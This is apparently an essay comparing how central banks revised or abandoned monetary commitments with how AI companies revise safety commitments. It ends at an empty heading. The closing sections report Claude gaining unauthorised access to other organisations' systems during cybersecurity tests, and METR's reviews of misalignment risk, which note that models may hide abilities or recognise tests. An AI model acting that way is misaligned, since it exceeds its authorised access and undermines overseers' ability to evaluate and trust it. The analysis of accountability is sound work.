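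The Bank of Canada had rejected a make-up rule and still raised rates only two weeks before the Fed, while the ECB raised them four months after the Fed. So a bank could be just as late without the rule. But the Bank of Canada had promised to keep rates low until the economy recovered, which suggests that specific promises about interest rates may have constrained banks more than the averaging rule did. Raising rates earlier was also not enough to prevent high inflation. Norway and New Zealand started about half a year before the Fed, and inflation in both countries still rose above 7%.

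The 2020 strategy most plausibly delayed the Fed's response by some months, mostly through the employment test, and contributed only modestly to the inflation. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the forecasts, because the same officials produced both and nobody can observe what they would have done in 2021 under the old wording.

### The 2025 reversal

The second review followed much the same procedure as the first. Federal Reserve staff wrote ten papers for it, and the committee discussed the strategy at five consecutive meetings from January to July (Federal Reserve, 2025). The Fed also held a research conference in May and ten public events around the country. It excluded the 2% target from the review in advance. The committee approved the new text unanimously, and Powell announced it on 22 August 2025.

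The Fed dropped the make-up rule and the word "shortfalls", and returned to a strategy close to its 2012 one. Powell said the 2020 version had put too much weight on one set of economic conditions, which may have caused confusion when conditions changed. He also said the Fed had never meant "shortfalls" as a promise to ignore an overheated job market. Anthropic employees later defended their old policy similarly, saying readers had taken it as firmer than it was.

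In his explanation, Powell admits that the rule suited only a world of low inflation, but he does not say that it made the Fed slower to respond to inflation. He could still make a good case that the Fed had learned something, because interest rates were well above zero and might remain higher than in the 2010s even once inflation was under control. The Fed was also giving up a rule it could have used to justify inflation above 2% in future, which a bank looking for an excuse would not do.

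The disadvantage of waiting for a scheduled review was that an outdated strategy stayed in force for more than three years. Powell had acknowledged in December 2021 that the surge in inflation was not the overshoot the Fed had planned. The Fed could have amended its strategy at any of its January meetings, but it reaffirmed the text in 2022, 2023 and 2024. This probably did little harm, since the Fed raised its rate by 5.25 points in 16 months from March 2022 regardless of what the text implied about overshooting. A bank that followed its published rules more literally would have found it harder to respond to the inflation.

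By August 2025, inflation had been above the target for more than four years. Powell said that long-term expectations in markets and surveys still appeared consistent with 2%. Market measures and professional forecasts largely support this, but household surveys support it less. In the University of Michigan's survey, the inflation people expected over the next five to ten years rose above 4% that spring, when the government announced large tariffs, and later fell back. The rise came before the new text, so the revision did not cause it, and few respondents would have known that a review was under way.

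The committee reaffirmed the new statement without changes in January 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Federal Open Market Committee reaffirms its “Statement on Longer-Run Goals”*, 2026). It had committed to another full review in roughly five years, but Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in the spring, did not wait that long. In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) named the members of a task force on inflation frameworks, including the economists Greg Mankiw and Thomas Sargent, and asked them to re-examine how the Fed understands and responds to the causes of inflation. Harvard FAS reports that the Fed's new task forces should make recommendations by the end of the year.

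In October, Warsh announced that the committee would devote one meeting in 2027 entirely to strategy, and he expected two in 2028. He acknowledged in his *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (Warsh, 2026) that inflation had been above the 2% goal for close to six years, but he kept the goal and promised to return to it. The five-year schedule guarantees a review but doesn't prevent earlier ones. This makes it less reassuring, because a chairman who can add a review at any time can also choose a convenient time.

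### The euro area, Norway and New Zealand

The ECB first defined price stability as inflation below 2%. In 2003 it clarified that it aimed for a rate "below, but close to, 2%". The wording didn't specify how close, and many thought the bank would worry more about 2.3% than about 1.5%. Inflation then spent most of the 2010s well below 2%. The bank announced a review in January 2020, extended it because of the pandemic, and in July 2021 adopted a symmetric target of 2%, meaning it considers inflation below the target as undesirable as inflation above it. The bank's Governing Council could make this decision itself because the EU treaties require price stability but don't define it with a number.

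Professional forecasters' long-range inflation expectations for the euro area rose from about 1.8% in mid-2021 to about 2% in early 2022. A believable change should have produced this rise, but inflation was also rising fast by then and could have lifted expectations that much on its own. Expectations went slightly above 2% later in 2022, when inflation passed 10%, before returning to 2%. At the assessment it had scheduled for 2025, the bank kept the target and said it would respond forcefully or persistently to large, lasting misses in either direction. Inflation was almost exactly 2% at the time, so the bank had little to gain from changing the target.

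Norway's government sets the inflation target for its central bank, Norges Bank. It chose 2.5% in 2001, when the country was about to spend much more of its oil revenue at home and the government expected this to raise costs faster than in neighbouring countries. By 2018 the government thought most of that adjustment was over, and most of Norway's trading partners aimed for 2%. It cut the target to 2% on 2 March, with immediate effect. A broader reform of the central bank's governing law was under way, but there was no regular schedule of reviews, and the timing surprised investors. The krone strengthened that day because a lower target suggested higher interest rates. Long-range inflation expectations then moved down towards 2%.

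New Zealand was the first country to adopt a formal inflation target. The finance minister and the governor of the Reserve Bank set it in a signed agreement, which they had to renew whenever a governor began a new term. The first agreement, in 1990, aimed for inflation between 0% and 2%. Critics complained that such a narrow band forced the bank to change interest rates sharply. Inflation had also drifted slightly above it by the 1996 election, and the incoming coalition widened the band to between 0% and 3%. In 2002, a new governor agreed to a band from 1% to 3%, which the bank had to meet on average over the medium term.

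Each change raised the midpoint by half a point, from 1% to 1.5% and then to 2%. Michelle Lewis and John McDermott, economists at the Reserve Bank, later found that inflation expectations shifted significantly when the target changed. People seem to have believed the new targets and adjusted to them, without concluding that the bank had given up on low inflation. But the new targets were still looser, so people had good reason to expect somewhat higher inflation than before.

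### The argument over raising the target while missing it

In 2022 and 2023, some economists proposed that the Fed and other central banks aim for inflation of about 3% instead of 2%. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, predicted in late 2022 that once inflation fell to 3%, there would be an intense debate about whether getting it down to 2% was worth the harm to the economy. He had suggested a target as high as 4% back in 2010, when inflation was low, so he at least had not invented the argument to excuse central banks for missing their targets.

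The longer-term case for a higher inflation target is that it gives a central bank more room to cut before it reaches the lower bound on interest rates. If the real interest rate is normally 1%, a bank with a 2% target will normally enter a recession with a rate of 3%, while a bank with a 3% target will have a rate of 4%. The Fed has often cut by about five percentage points, so the extra point would be valuable.

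The immediate case against the 2% target was about jobs. If reducing inflation from 3% to 2% required unemployment to be one percentage point higher for a year, about 1.7 million more people in the United States would be out of work. If the long-term case against the target is also sound, they would lose their jobs for a target the bank should not have chosen.

Opponents replied that a target which rises whenever inflation does is no longer a target. Suppose inflation is 4% and the bank raises its goal from 2% to 3%. People may reasonably wonder whether it will raise the goal again after the next shock. If they see a 25% chance of another one-point increase, they will expect long-run inflation of 3.25% on average, and the bank will have trouble achieving even its new goal. The bank would also break its commitment to people who had relied on the old goal. An investor who lent money for ten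 years expecting 2% inflation would get back about 9% less in real terms if inflation were 3% instead.

In December 2022 Powell said the Fed was not considering raising its inflation target and was not going to, though he allowed that it might be a longer-run project. According to Brookings, even advocates of a higher target think it unwise to raise it while inflation is above 2%. In 2023 Jason Furman, a former White House economist, favoured a higher target but wanted the Fed to approach it carefully.

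Inflation then fell from about 7% to below 3% without the sharp rise in unemployment that many economists had expected, which weakened the argument about jobs. Powell credits the recovery of supply chains and people's confidence in the 2% goal. If he is right about confidence, announcing a higher goal in 2022 could have led to more job losses as inflation came down. But getting from 3% to 2% has proved difficult. In June 2026, Fed officials expected inflation of 3.6% for the year, according to KBRA's *In His First Meeting as Federal Reserve Chairman*.

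The advice to wait therefore has a weakness. A bank that may change its target only while meeting it could be stuck with a poor target for a long time, and the Fed would not have had a clear opportunity since early 2021. If the Fed announced that it would first return inflation to 2% and then raise its target to 3%, people would ask why it should put the economy through a slowdown to reach a rate it intends to abandon, and they might doubt that it would get inflation back to 2%.

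The record also suggests that the rule against changing a missed target is too broad. In 2020 US inflation was below the Fed's target, and the Fed responded by promising to try harder to reach 2% on average. That moved its goal further from its recent performance. New Zealand in 1996 and Norway in 2018 moved their targets towards the inflation they already had, which looks more suspicious, but people believed the new targets anyway. In both cases the miss was small and outsiders could check the reason for the change. Raising a target to 3% with inflation at 6% or 7% would have been a much harder test of credibility, and none of these banks has tried it.

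### Reviews by banks that people already trust

Most of these revisions did little visible damage to trust. This may be because planned reviews protect a bank's credibility, or because banks tend to hold them only when they already have plenty of it. A distrusted bank may be afraid to reopen its rules, and if it does reopen them, it probably won't have five calm years to prepare. Argentina changed its target in late 2017, when inflation was above 20%, with much worse results.

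Simply comparing expectations before and after a review can't separate the two explanations, but some cases help. Norway gave markets almost no warning, but people still believed its new target. This suggests that the bank's past record and the government's reasons mattered more than advance notice, at least for a small change. The American surveys support a similar conclusion. Few households noticed the review, so it can't be what kept their expectations steady.

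A review can't easily create trust that a central bank lacks, as Japan's experience shows. The Bank of Japan adopted a 2% inflation target in 2013, after years in which prices hardly rose. In September 2016 it published a comprehensive assessment of its policy and promised to keep expanding the money supply until inflation exceeded 2% and stayed above it. Long-range inflation expectations still remained well below 2% for years. The bank had explained its policy in detail, but people had never seen it deliver 2% inflation for long.

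Canada's early history is the best evidence that the renewal process itself can help credibility. The country had no record of meeting inflation targets in 1991, and the Liberal opposition criticised the central bank's tight policy during the 1993 election campaign. The Liberals won and replaced the governor, but that December they and the bank extended the targets to 1998. People could then see that the targets had survived a change of government. Inflation had already fallen below 2%, though, so the renewal was not the only thing people were learning from.

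## Central banks that dropped commitments under pressure

Central banks that hold planned reviews can schedule them for calm years, but other central banks and governments have dropped commitments during a war, a run on the currency or a surge in inflation, sometimes days after repeating them. Critics see Anthropic's revision as this kind of retreat, so it matters whether people believed these institutions afterwards.

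### The gold standard and its wartime exception

Under the gold standard, a government fixed the price of gold in its own currency and let people exchange banknotes for gold at that price. *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (Bordo and Kydland, 1992) describes this as a commitment device. A government that has borrowed heavily is tempted to print money and repay its lenders in a currency worth less, and a fixed gold price prevents that.

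The rule had an escape clause that let a government stop exchanging notes for gold, print money and borrow during a major war, on the understanding that it would return to the old price after the war and a period of adjustment. In Bordo and Kydland's version, that period should be the same length after every war. A government that delays beyond it because the taxes needed would be unpopular has broken the rule, even if it still promises to return.

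In February 1797, when France was threatening to invade and the Bank of England was running out of gold, the British government allowed the Bank to stop redeeming its notes for gold. People expected the suspension to last a few months, but it lasted 24 years. After the war ended in 1815, the Bank had resumption dates set for 1816 and 1818 postponed. Bordo and Kydland count these postponements as breaches, each of which gave the public a reason to doubt that gold payments would ever resume. But in 1819 Parliament passed a timetable for resumption, over the objections of farmers and Birmingham manufacturers hurt by falling prices, and by 1821 the Bank was redeeming notes at the old gold price.

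The second suspension began with the First World War. An official committee recommended in 1918 that Britain return to the old rate of $4.87 to the pound, and from 1920 the Bank forced prices down to reach that rate. Winston Churchill, then chancellor, announced the return in April 1925, against the advice of John Maynard Keynes. Bordo and Kydland think the successful return of 1821 may have helped Britain pay for more of the First World War with debt and paper money, because lenders had seen the country keep such a promise before.

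In 1931 Britain left the gold standard in peacetime. A banking crisis spread from Austria and Germany that summer, and foreigners withdrew gold from London faster than the Bank of England could borrow to replace it. A new government took office in August largely to defend the pound, but it abandoned gold on 21 September. Ministers called this a suspension too, but they set no date or gold price for returning, and Britain never returned. By December the pound had lost about 30% of its value against the dollar.

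Investors do not seem to have panicked about long-term inflation. In 1932 the government asked the holders of about £2 billion of war bonds to accept 3.5% interest instead of 5%, and roughly nine in ten agreed. People who expected high inflation would have wanted their money back. The government did promote the exchange with a patriotic campaign, and falling prices worldwide made inflation a remote worry. Still, the government could borrow more cheaply than before, even though its famous monetary promise had just failed.

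Bordo and Kydland suggest telling a legitimate suspension from a change of regime by looking at official statements, parliamentary debates, how often a country suspends, and what people do with their money. They also consider governments that adjust a rule because they have learned something. If people accept that explanation, they should behave roughly as if the new rule had applied from the start. The more people suspect that the explanation is an excuse, the more they will change their behaviour to protect themselves from the next one.

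Italy paid higher interest when lenders doubted its commitment to gold. It left the gold standard in 1866, a year after adopting it, returned in 1883 and left again in 1894. During the first suspension, investors demanded over two percentage points more interest a year from Italy than from France. The gap almost vanished while Italy was back on gold, then widened to about two points when it left again. After 1902 the gap shrank to about half a point, even though Italy had not returned to gold. By then the government was often running a surplus and the money supply was growing slowly, so Italy was behaving as if the rule still applied. Lenders apparently cared more about that behavior than about the formal promise, though it took most of a decade to convince them.

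### Britain after the exchange rate mechanism

Britain made another promise about its currency in October 1990, when it joined the European exchange rate mechanism (ERM) and agreed to keep the pound within 6% of 2.95 German marks. British inflation was above 10% and the government had a poor record of controlling it, so ministers hoped that tying the pound to the mark would give them some of the German central bank's credibility.

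Britain's promise to hold the pound's value against the German mark soon required it to keep interest rates high during a recession, because Germany was keeping its own rates high to contain the inflation that followed reunification. On 10 September 1992 the prime minister, John Major, said that devaluing would betray the country's future. Six days later, after heavy selling of the pound, the government raised its interest rate from 10% to 12%, announced a further rise to 15%, and spent billions of pounds of reserves. That evening it suspended Britain's membership of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism. The pound fell by about 15% against the mark over the following weeks.

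Norman Lamont, the chancellor, announced on 8 October that the government would instead aim for inflation of between 1% and 4% as a replacement, and for the lower half of that range by the end of the parliament. The Bank of England began publishing an independent inflation report in early 1993, and from 1994 the government released the minutes of the monthly meetings at which the chancellor and the Bank's governor discussed interest rates. The chancellor still set rates, but the public could now see when he had overruled the Bank.

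Inflation averaged under 3% from the exit to the spring of 1997, partly because high unemployment left firms little room to raise prices despite the cheaper pound. Long-range inflation expectations in the bond market rose after the exit and fell back during 1993, but in early 1997 they were still a little above 4%, well over the target. Even after more than four years of low inflation, investors evidently thought that some future chancellor would give in to pressure and let inflation rise.

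On 6 May 1997 the new Labour government announced that it would let the Bank of England set interest rates. Long-range inflation expectations, as measured by bond prices, fell by about half a percentage point within days and were below 3% by the end of 1998. New pension rules were also raising demand for some government bonds that year, which makes the measure less exact, but they are less likely to explain the immediate fall. Since inflation itself hadn't changed that week, the fall is strong evidence that outside control adds credibility that good conduct alone can't.

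But independence might have achieved less without the Bank's earlier record. By 1997 the Bank had spent four years publishing forecasts and advice that outsiders could check, and it took over a target people already understood.

### The Swiss franc floor

On 6 September 2011, the Swiss National Bank (SNB) promised to buy foreign currency without limit to stop the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. It did so because investors frightened by the euro crisis had been buying francs, which made Swiss exports expensive. The bank regularly said it would defend this floor with "utmost determination".

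On 5 January 2015, the Swiss National Bank's chairman, Thomas Jordan, called its exchange-rate floor against the euro "absolutely central", according to Bosley and Riecher's *SNB Officials Eating Words Risk Long-Lasting Market Indigestion*. His deputy, Jean-Pierre Danthine, said on 12 January that the floor had to remain the pillar of Swiss monetary policy. The bank abolished it on 15 January with immediate effect. AFP's *Market impact* (2015) put the franc's rise at 20%.

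Economists disagree about how far investors had expected the exit. In mid-2014, 14% of 22 economists polled by Bloomberg expected the bank to lift the floor by the end of 2015, Swissinfo reported. The prices of options, contracts that pay out if a currency passes a certain price, give a more continuous measure. *Financial Markets' Views about the Euro-Swiss Franc Floor* (Jermann) used them to put the chance that the floor would survive another three months at 95% in August 2014. But *On the Credibility of the Euro/Swiss Franc Floor* (Hertrich and Zimmermann, 2017) found that the implied chance of a break rose to about 50% shortly before the exit. *The discontinuation of the EUR/CHF minimum exchange rate in January 2015* (Funke, Loermann and Moessner, 2017) reached 45–50% by another method.

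The last figure sounds more alarming than it is. Funke and colleagues estimate a range of possible exchange rates a month ahead and count the share below 1.20. By mid-January the euro was trading almost exactly at 1.20 and their range was centred there, so close to half of it had to lie below the floor, even if investors expected only a trivial dip. The centre moved to around 1.05 only on the day of the exit. *Toward Removal of the Swiss Franc Cap* (Mirkov, Pozdeev and Söderlind, 2016) found no significant shift in expectations before the exit, and found that the bank's repeated pledges had made the floor more credible while it lasted. Most investors probably did believe the bank, partly because of its pledges.

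The Swiss National Bank's explanation for dropping its exchange-rate floor changed somewhat. On the day, Jordan (2015), in *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates*, said that the floor was "no longer justified" because the economy had had time to adjust and the euro was falling against the dollar, taking the franc down with it. By April, Jordan (2015), in *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate*, was stressing that the floor was unsustainable because holding it would have required permanent and rapidly growing purchases of currency. The bank's spending lends that some support. MarketPulse (2016), citing the bank's annual report, put its foreign currency purchases in 2015 at 86.1 billion francs, the vast majority of it spent in January.

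Jordan also had a good defence of the surprise. Suppose the bank had announced that it would drop the floor in a month, and traders expected the euro to fall to 1.05 francs. Anyone with a million euros could have sold them to the bank for 1.2 million francs, waited, and bought back about 1.14 million euros. Holders of euros would have rushed to do this, and the bank would have had to pay them all or break its promise that day. Jordan told an interviewer that the sudden exit had avoided an "enormous" speculative attack (Central Banking, *Shock end to euro floor avoided 'enormous' speculative attack, says SNB's Jordan*). A bank that fixes a price therefore has to keep denying that it will stop until the moment it does. Officials who may have to do this should probably say less in the meantime, since nothing obliged the SNB's officials to call the floor central to its policy ten days before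 they removed it.

The SNB cut its interest rate to −0.75% on the same day, so banks paid to hold francs with it. *Monetary policy in 2015* (Maechler, 2015) describes this charge and the SNB's readiness to buy foreign currency as the "two complementary and mutually reinforcing pillars" of its policy. The SNB kept its rate negative for more than seven years.

The Swiss National Bank's statements lost some of their influence after it dropped the currency peg. Karsten Junius, a bank economist quoted by Bosley and Riecher, thought that statements alone would hardly weaken the franc any more. A year later, Bond Vigilantes' *A look at the Swiss economy a year after the currency peg break* (2016) reported a survey showing that Swiss consumers' confidence in the bank's policy had dropped by nine percentage points. By then, consumers also had other reasons to be unhappy, including worries about jobs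 and the bank's record loss of 23 billion francs.

Belief in low and stable inflation held up much better. Prices were falling by 1.3% a year at the end of 2015, largely because the stronger franc had made imports cheaper. In *After the minimum exchange rate*, Zurbrügg (2015) had predicted this in March and pointed out that medium-term inflation expectations were still positive. Inflation was positive again by 2017, and in 2022 it peaked at about 3.5% in Switzerland while passing 10% in the euro area. The floor had been a means of keeping prices stable, so people could stop believing what the bank said about the exchange rate and still trust it to control inflation.

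### The Australian yield target

In March 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia promised to hold the interest rate, or yield, on three-year government bonds at about 0.25%. It hoped to make borrowing cheap through the pandemic and to show that it did not expect to raise its main rate for years. It later cut the target to 0.1% and moved it to a bond maturing in April 2024.

The economy recovered much faster than the bank had expected. In February 2021 its board considered dropping the target but decided to keep it, and in March the governor, Philip Lowe, said the bank was not considering removing it. On 27 October, new figures showed underlying inflation back above 2%. Investors waited for the bank to defend its target by buying bonds, but it did not. Over the next two days the yield rose from 0.24% to 0.77%, which would have cost someone holding a million dollars' worth of the bond roughly $13,000.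 The board formally dropped the target on 2 November.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the Yield Target*, an unusually frank account published the following June, concludes that the target lowered borrowing costs when the economy most needed it, but that the exit was "disorderly" and damaged the bank's reputation. Lowe had to choose between waiting a few days for the board and spending money on a target that was already losing credibility. The board supported his decision to wait, but admitted that it should have discussed in advance what to do in that situation.

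The bank had passed up easier chances to drop the target. In August and September 2021, the yield on the target bond fell close to zero, well below the target, because a new outbreak of Covid-19 had made investors cautious. Ending the target then would have moved the market very little. Senior staff had discussed ending it in July, partly to avoid being forced to do so later, but the bank worried about the outbreak and wanted to keep the target as insurance. The same reasoning will appeal to anyone whose promise is not yet causing trouble.

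According to the review, investors know that the bank's forecasts depend on events, but most took the target as a strong commitment to hold the yield down until the bond matured. The bank had said that it would end the target before raising its main rate, but it had never said that it might end the target before April 2024. It had also reinforced the commitment several times. An escape clause in March 2020 would have weakened the promise somewhat, but investors would have known that it was conditional.

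For much of 2021 the Reserve Bank of Australia said that it did not expect to raise its main interest rate until 2024, provided that inflation and wages developed as it forecast. Many people remembered only the date, and when the bank raised the rate in May 2022 they thought it had broken a promise. The bank acknowledged in its *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* that this did "considerable reputational damage". In November 2022 its governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to people who had taken out mortgages because of what the bank had said. The government did not reappoint him when his term ended in 2023.

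The bank's bond purchase programme is a useful comparison because the same officials ran it in the same economy. They committed to a few months of purchases at a time and explained before each decision what would influence it. The programme was almost eight times as large as the purchases made for the yield target, and it ended in February 2022 without much trouble.

As in Switzerland, the damage was mostly limited to one kind of promise. Inflation reached 7.8% in late 2022, but long-term inflation expectations stayed close to the middle of the bank's 2–3% target range. The board now thinks it is unlikely to use a yield target again, and concedes that any similar promise may be less effective in future.

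### Two loosened targets: Brazil and Argentina

A central bank that misses its inflation target may be unable to return to it quickly without causing a deep recession. Brazil and Argentina both announced higher targets after missing theirs.

The Brazilian real fell from about 2.3 per dollar in early 2002 to almost 4 that October, as investors feared that Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva would win the presidential election and default on the country's debt. Imports became more expensive, and inflation reached 12.5% for the year against a target of 3.5%. Brazilian rules required the head of the central bank to explain such a miss in an open letter to the finance minister. Henrique Meirelles, whom Lula had just appointed, signed the letter on 21 January 2003.

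His letter divided the overshoot into its causes and calculated how much of each the bank would accept. The target for 2003 was 4%. The bank added 1.7 points for increases it couldn't prevent in regulated prices, such as electricity. It estimated that inflation left over from 2002 would add another 4.2 points, and proposed to eliminate a third of that in the first year and tolerate the remaining 2.8.

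4.0 + 1.7 + 2.8 = 8.5%

The bank would therefore aim for 8.5% in 2003 and 5.5% in 2004. In the letter, it also estimated that keeping to 4% would shrink the economy by about 7%. Readers could dispute any of these numbers and see that a smaller shock would have led to a lower target. The original target remained officially in force, so the bank would have to write another letter if it missed that target again.

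The day after Meirelles signed, the bank raised its interest rate from 25% to 25.5%, and in February to 26.5%. Inflation was 9.3% in 2003, slightly above the adjusted target. It fell to 7.6% in 2004, about two points above that year's target, and to 5.7% in 2005. Forecasters' expectations for inflation over the next twelve months fell from about 11% at the start of 2003 to about 6% at the end, and the real recovered to about 2.9 to the dollar.

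Other factors besides the letter helped Brazil recover. Lula's government had also tightened its budget, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) loan was in place, and much of the panic had been about what Lula might do. After he had governed cautiously for a few months, the real would probably have recovered whatever the bank wrote. Higher interest rates also helped bring inflation down, and growth that year was weak.

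Argentina began with a worse reputation. Bordo and Kydland list it with Italy among the countries that repeatedly adopted and abandoned the gold standard. Argentina defaulted in 2001, and until 2015 its government published inflation figures that few economists believed. In 2016 its central bank set targets to bring inflation down to 5% by 2019. Inflation in 2017 was almost 25%, against a target of 12% to 17%.

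At a press conference on 28 December 2017, Argentina's cabinet chief and two economic ministers raised the 2018 inflation target from 10% to 15% and put off the 5% goal by a year. The central bank's governor, Federico Sturzenegger, sat beside them. The ministers said, correctly, that bringing inflation down was taking longer than planned, but they published no calculation like Brazil's. Twelve days later the bank cut its interest rate from 28.75% to 28%, and it cut the rate again that January.

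Forecasters had expected inflation of about 17% in 2018. By the end of January they expected about 19%, above both the old target and the new one. The peso fell from about 19 to the dollar at the end of December to 25 by mid-May, when the government was already asking the IMF for help. Sturzenegger resigned in June. By the end of the year the peso had lost half its value, and inflation was 48%.

Rising American interest rates, a severe drought that ruined much of the soya harvest, and heavy foreign borrowing would have hurt Argentina anyway. The January rise in expectations is the part most plausibly due to the announcement, because it came before most of that trouble. It was only about two points, far smaller than the collapse that followed.

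Argentina had loosened its target by 5 points and Brazil by 4.5, and both were moving their targets towards the inflation they already had, so neither the size nor the direction of the change explains the different results. Brazil's central bank explained its change and then made an unpopular interest rate decision. In Argentina, elected ministers visibly made the change for the bank, whose next interest rate decision was the one they seemed to want. An investor who watched only these first decisions after the announcements would have guessed correctly which bank would bring inflation down.

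### What the cases have in common

| Case | Stated reason | Notice | Replacement | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1797 | War and a run on gold | None | Return to the old price after the war | Returned in 1821, after delays |
| Britain, 1914 | War | None | Return to the old price after the war | Returned in 1925 |
| Britain, 1931 | Loss of gold | None | None at first | Never returned, but kept inflation low |
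| Britain, 1992 | Could not hold the pound | None, six days after a pledge | Inflation target within about three weeks | Low inflation; independent central bank from 1997 |
| Switzerland, 2015 | Floor no longer justified, later unsustainable | None, three days after a pledge | Negative interest rate and currency purchases | Used both for years |
| Australia, 2021 | Faster recovery and higher inflation | None, though investors guessed | Looser guidance on interest rates | Raised rates six months later, well before 2024 |
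| Brazil, 2003 | Itemised shocks | At the start of the target year | Higher targets for two years | Raised interest rates; missed the first target by about one point and the second by about two, but inflation fell |
| Argentina, 2017 | Slower progress than planned | Days before the target year | Higher targets for two years | Cut interest rates; missed by more than 30 points |

Advance notice seems to have mattered least. The banks and governments that defended a price could give almost none, yet most of them recovered. Argentina gave about as much notice as Brazil.

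A replacement rule helped Britain after 1992, but one was not enough for Argentina, and Britain managed without one in 1931. Giving a detailed reason helped mainly because outsiders could check the institution's later actions against it. The Swiss and Australian central banks had better records on inflation than Argentina's, and those records probably protected them more than anything they said when they dropped their commitments.

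Later conduct fits the outcomes best, partly because the comparison is circular. When the economy improves, a central bank can keep its new promise more easily, and both its conduct and its credibility look good. Argentina's bank might have met a 15% inflation target in a year without a drought. Conduct also takes time to observe. Brazil needed about a year to bring short-term inflation expectations down, and Britain needed more than five years and a change in who set interest rates to bring long-term expectations near its target.

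Eight cases can't show how much each of these factors matters. Even if each column of the table held only a yes or a no, there would be 16 possible combinations, and eight cases could cover at most half of them. Four of the eight are British, and all are famous, most of them because they ended unusually well or badly. Each also coincided with a war, an election or a financial crisis that would have moved expectations on its own.

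A few cases can still refute a general claim. Britain after 1992 shows that an institution can break a promise under pressure, days after repeating it, and later be believed again. Argentina shows that people won't necessarily believe a looser promise just because it is more realistic than the one it replaces.

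## Whether the lessons of central banking apply to AI companies

Britain and Brazil regained trust after dropping their promises because inflation came down and everybody could see it in the official monthly figures. An AI company can't recover in quite the same way, because nobody publishes the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe, and a company could run a large risk for years before anything went wrong.

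### What a good record can prove

Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a central bank is committed to its inflation target. Suppose also that inflation ends the year close to the target 90% of the time under a committed bank and 50% of the time under an uncommitted one. After five years in a row close to the target, people who update by Bayes' rule will think there is a 95% chance that the bank is committed.

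Suppose a careful AI company has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a careless one has a 5% chance, and people think a company is equally likely to be either. After five years without a catastrophe, they should raise their belief that the company is careful from 50% to only 56%, because a careless company would get through five years safely 77% of the time. They would need about 59 safe years to reach 95%. This calculation assumes the risk stays the same each year, but each new model may bring new dangers.

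So an AI company can't rebuild trust just by avoiding catastrophe. Smaller failures happen often enough to be more informative, but the company has to find them first. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

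So for about seven months, Anthropic's record looked better than it was, even to the company itself. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed that month that it had overlooked a gap in its misuse classifiers for eleven months. If nobody used the models to make a weapon in that time, the classifiers can't be the only reason.

A count of incidents also depends on how hard the company looks for them, so the company that reports the most may be the most diligent. Inflation figures usually don't have this problem because an agency separate from the central bank compiles them.

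### Profits, rivals and mandates

Central bankers may be tempted to let inflation rise to create jobs or please politicians, but they don't earn more when it does, and the law gives them a goal and usually requires them to explain when they miss it. An AI company writes its own safety commitments, and if it skips a pause it promised, it keeps revenue it would otherwise have lost. Its duty to the public also competes with its duty to investors.

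Central banks also have no direct rivals. If the Federal Reserve lets inflation rise, Canadians keep using Canadian dollars, and the Bank of Canada can still aim for 2%. But an AI company that pauses may lose customers and researchers to competitors within months. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists a commercial "race to the bottom" among the things that make AI's risks worse.

Exchange rate promises are a closer parallel to a unilateral pause. Britain's promise to hold the pound against the mark became too hard to keep, largely because of German decisions. The inflation target that replaced it was easier to keep because Britain could control its own inflation over a few years. An AI company is also more likely to keep a promise about its own staffing, testing or reporting than one that its rivals' actions can make harder to keep.

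Central banks can also recover from their mistakes. Brazil brought its inflation back down within three years, and people could wait to see whether the bank kept its new promise. When the risk is catastrophic, people can't wait for an AI company to fail before they have good evidence of whether it will keep its promise.

### Which lessons carry over

Australia's lesson, that whoever makes a promise should say when it may end early, applies almost unchanged to AI companies. Even a company that cannot measure catastrophic risk can state when a promise will lapse, although it still needs a condition that outsiders can recognise.

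Planned reviews should help too, though Canada's five-year interval would be far too long for policies that change as fast as Anthropic's. The yearly review that California requires seems a better fit.

Brazil's itemised letter is harder for AI companies to copy, because no company can yet say that a competitor's release added 1.7 points of risk and that it will accept 1.2 of them. A company can publish its reasoning, but readers can't test it in the same way.

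Britain's experience in 1997 showed that outside control can add credibility that good results alone don't. That lesson seems to apply even more strongly to AI companies. An AI company's good years prove much less than a central bank's, so it has more to gain from letting outsiders check or control what it does.

### METR's reviews of the Risk Reports

There is no official statistic, so the public has had to rely mostly on METR's reviews of Anthropic's own assessments. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR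 would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because there were no public reports of the model automating a key field.

In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Misaligned models are those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new estimate for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

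They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had already conceded part of this. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

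The reason METR gave matters as much as its agreement. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, that reason will stop applying as models improve. Britain's low inflation after 1992 was similarly hard to interpret while high unemployment was helping to hold prices down.

This was also a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

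### The November assessment and its redactions

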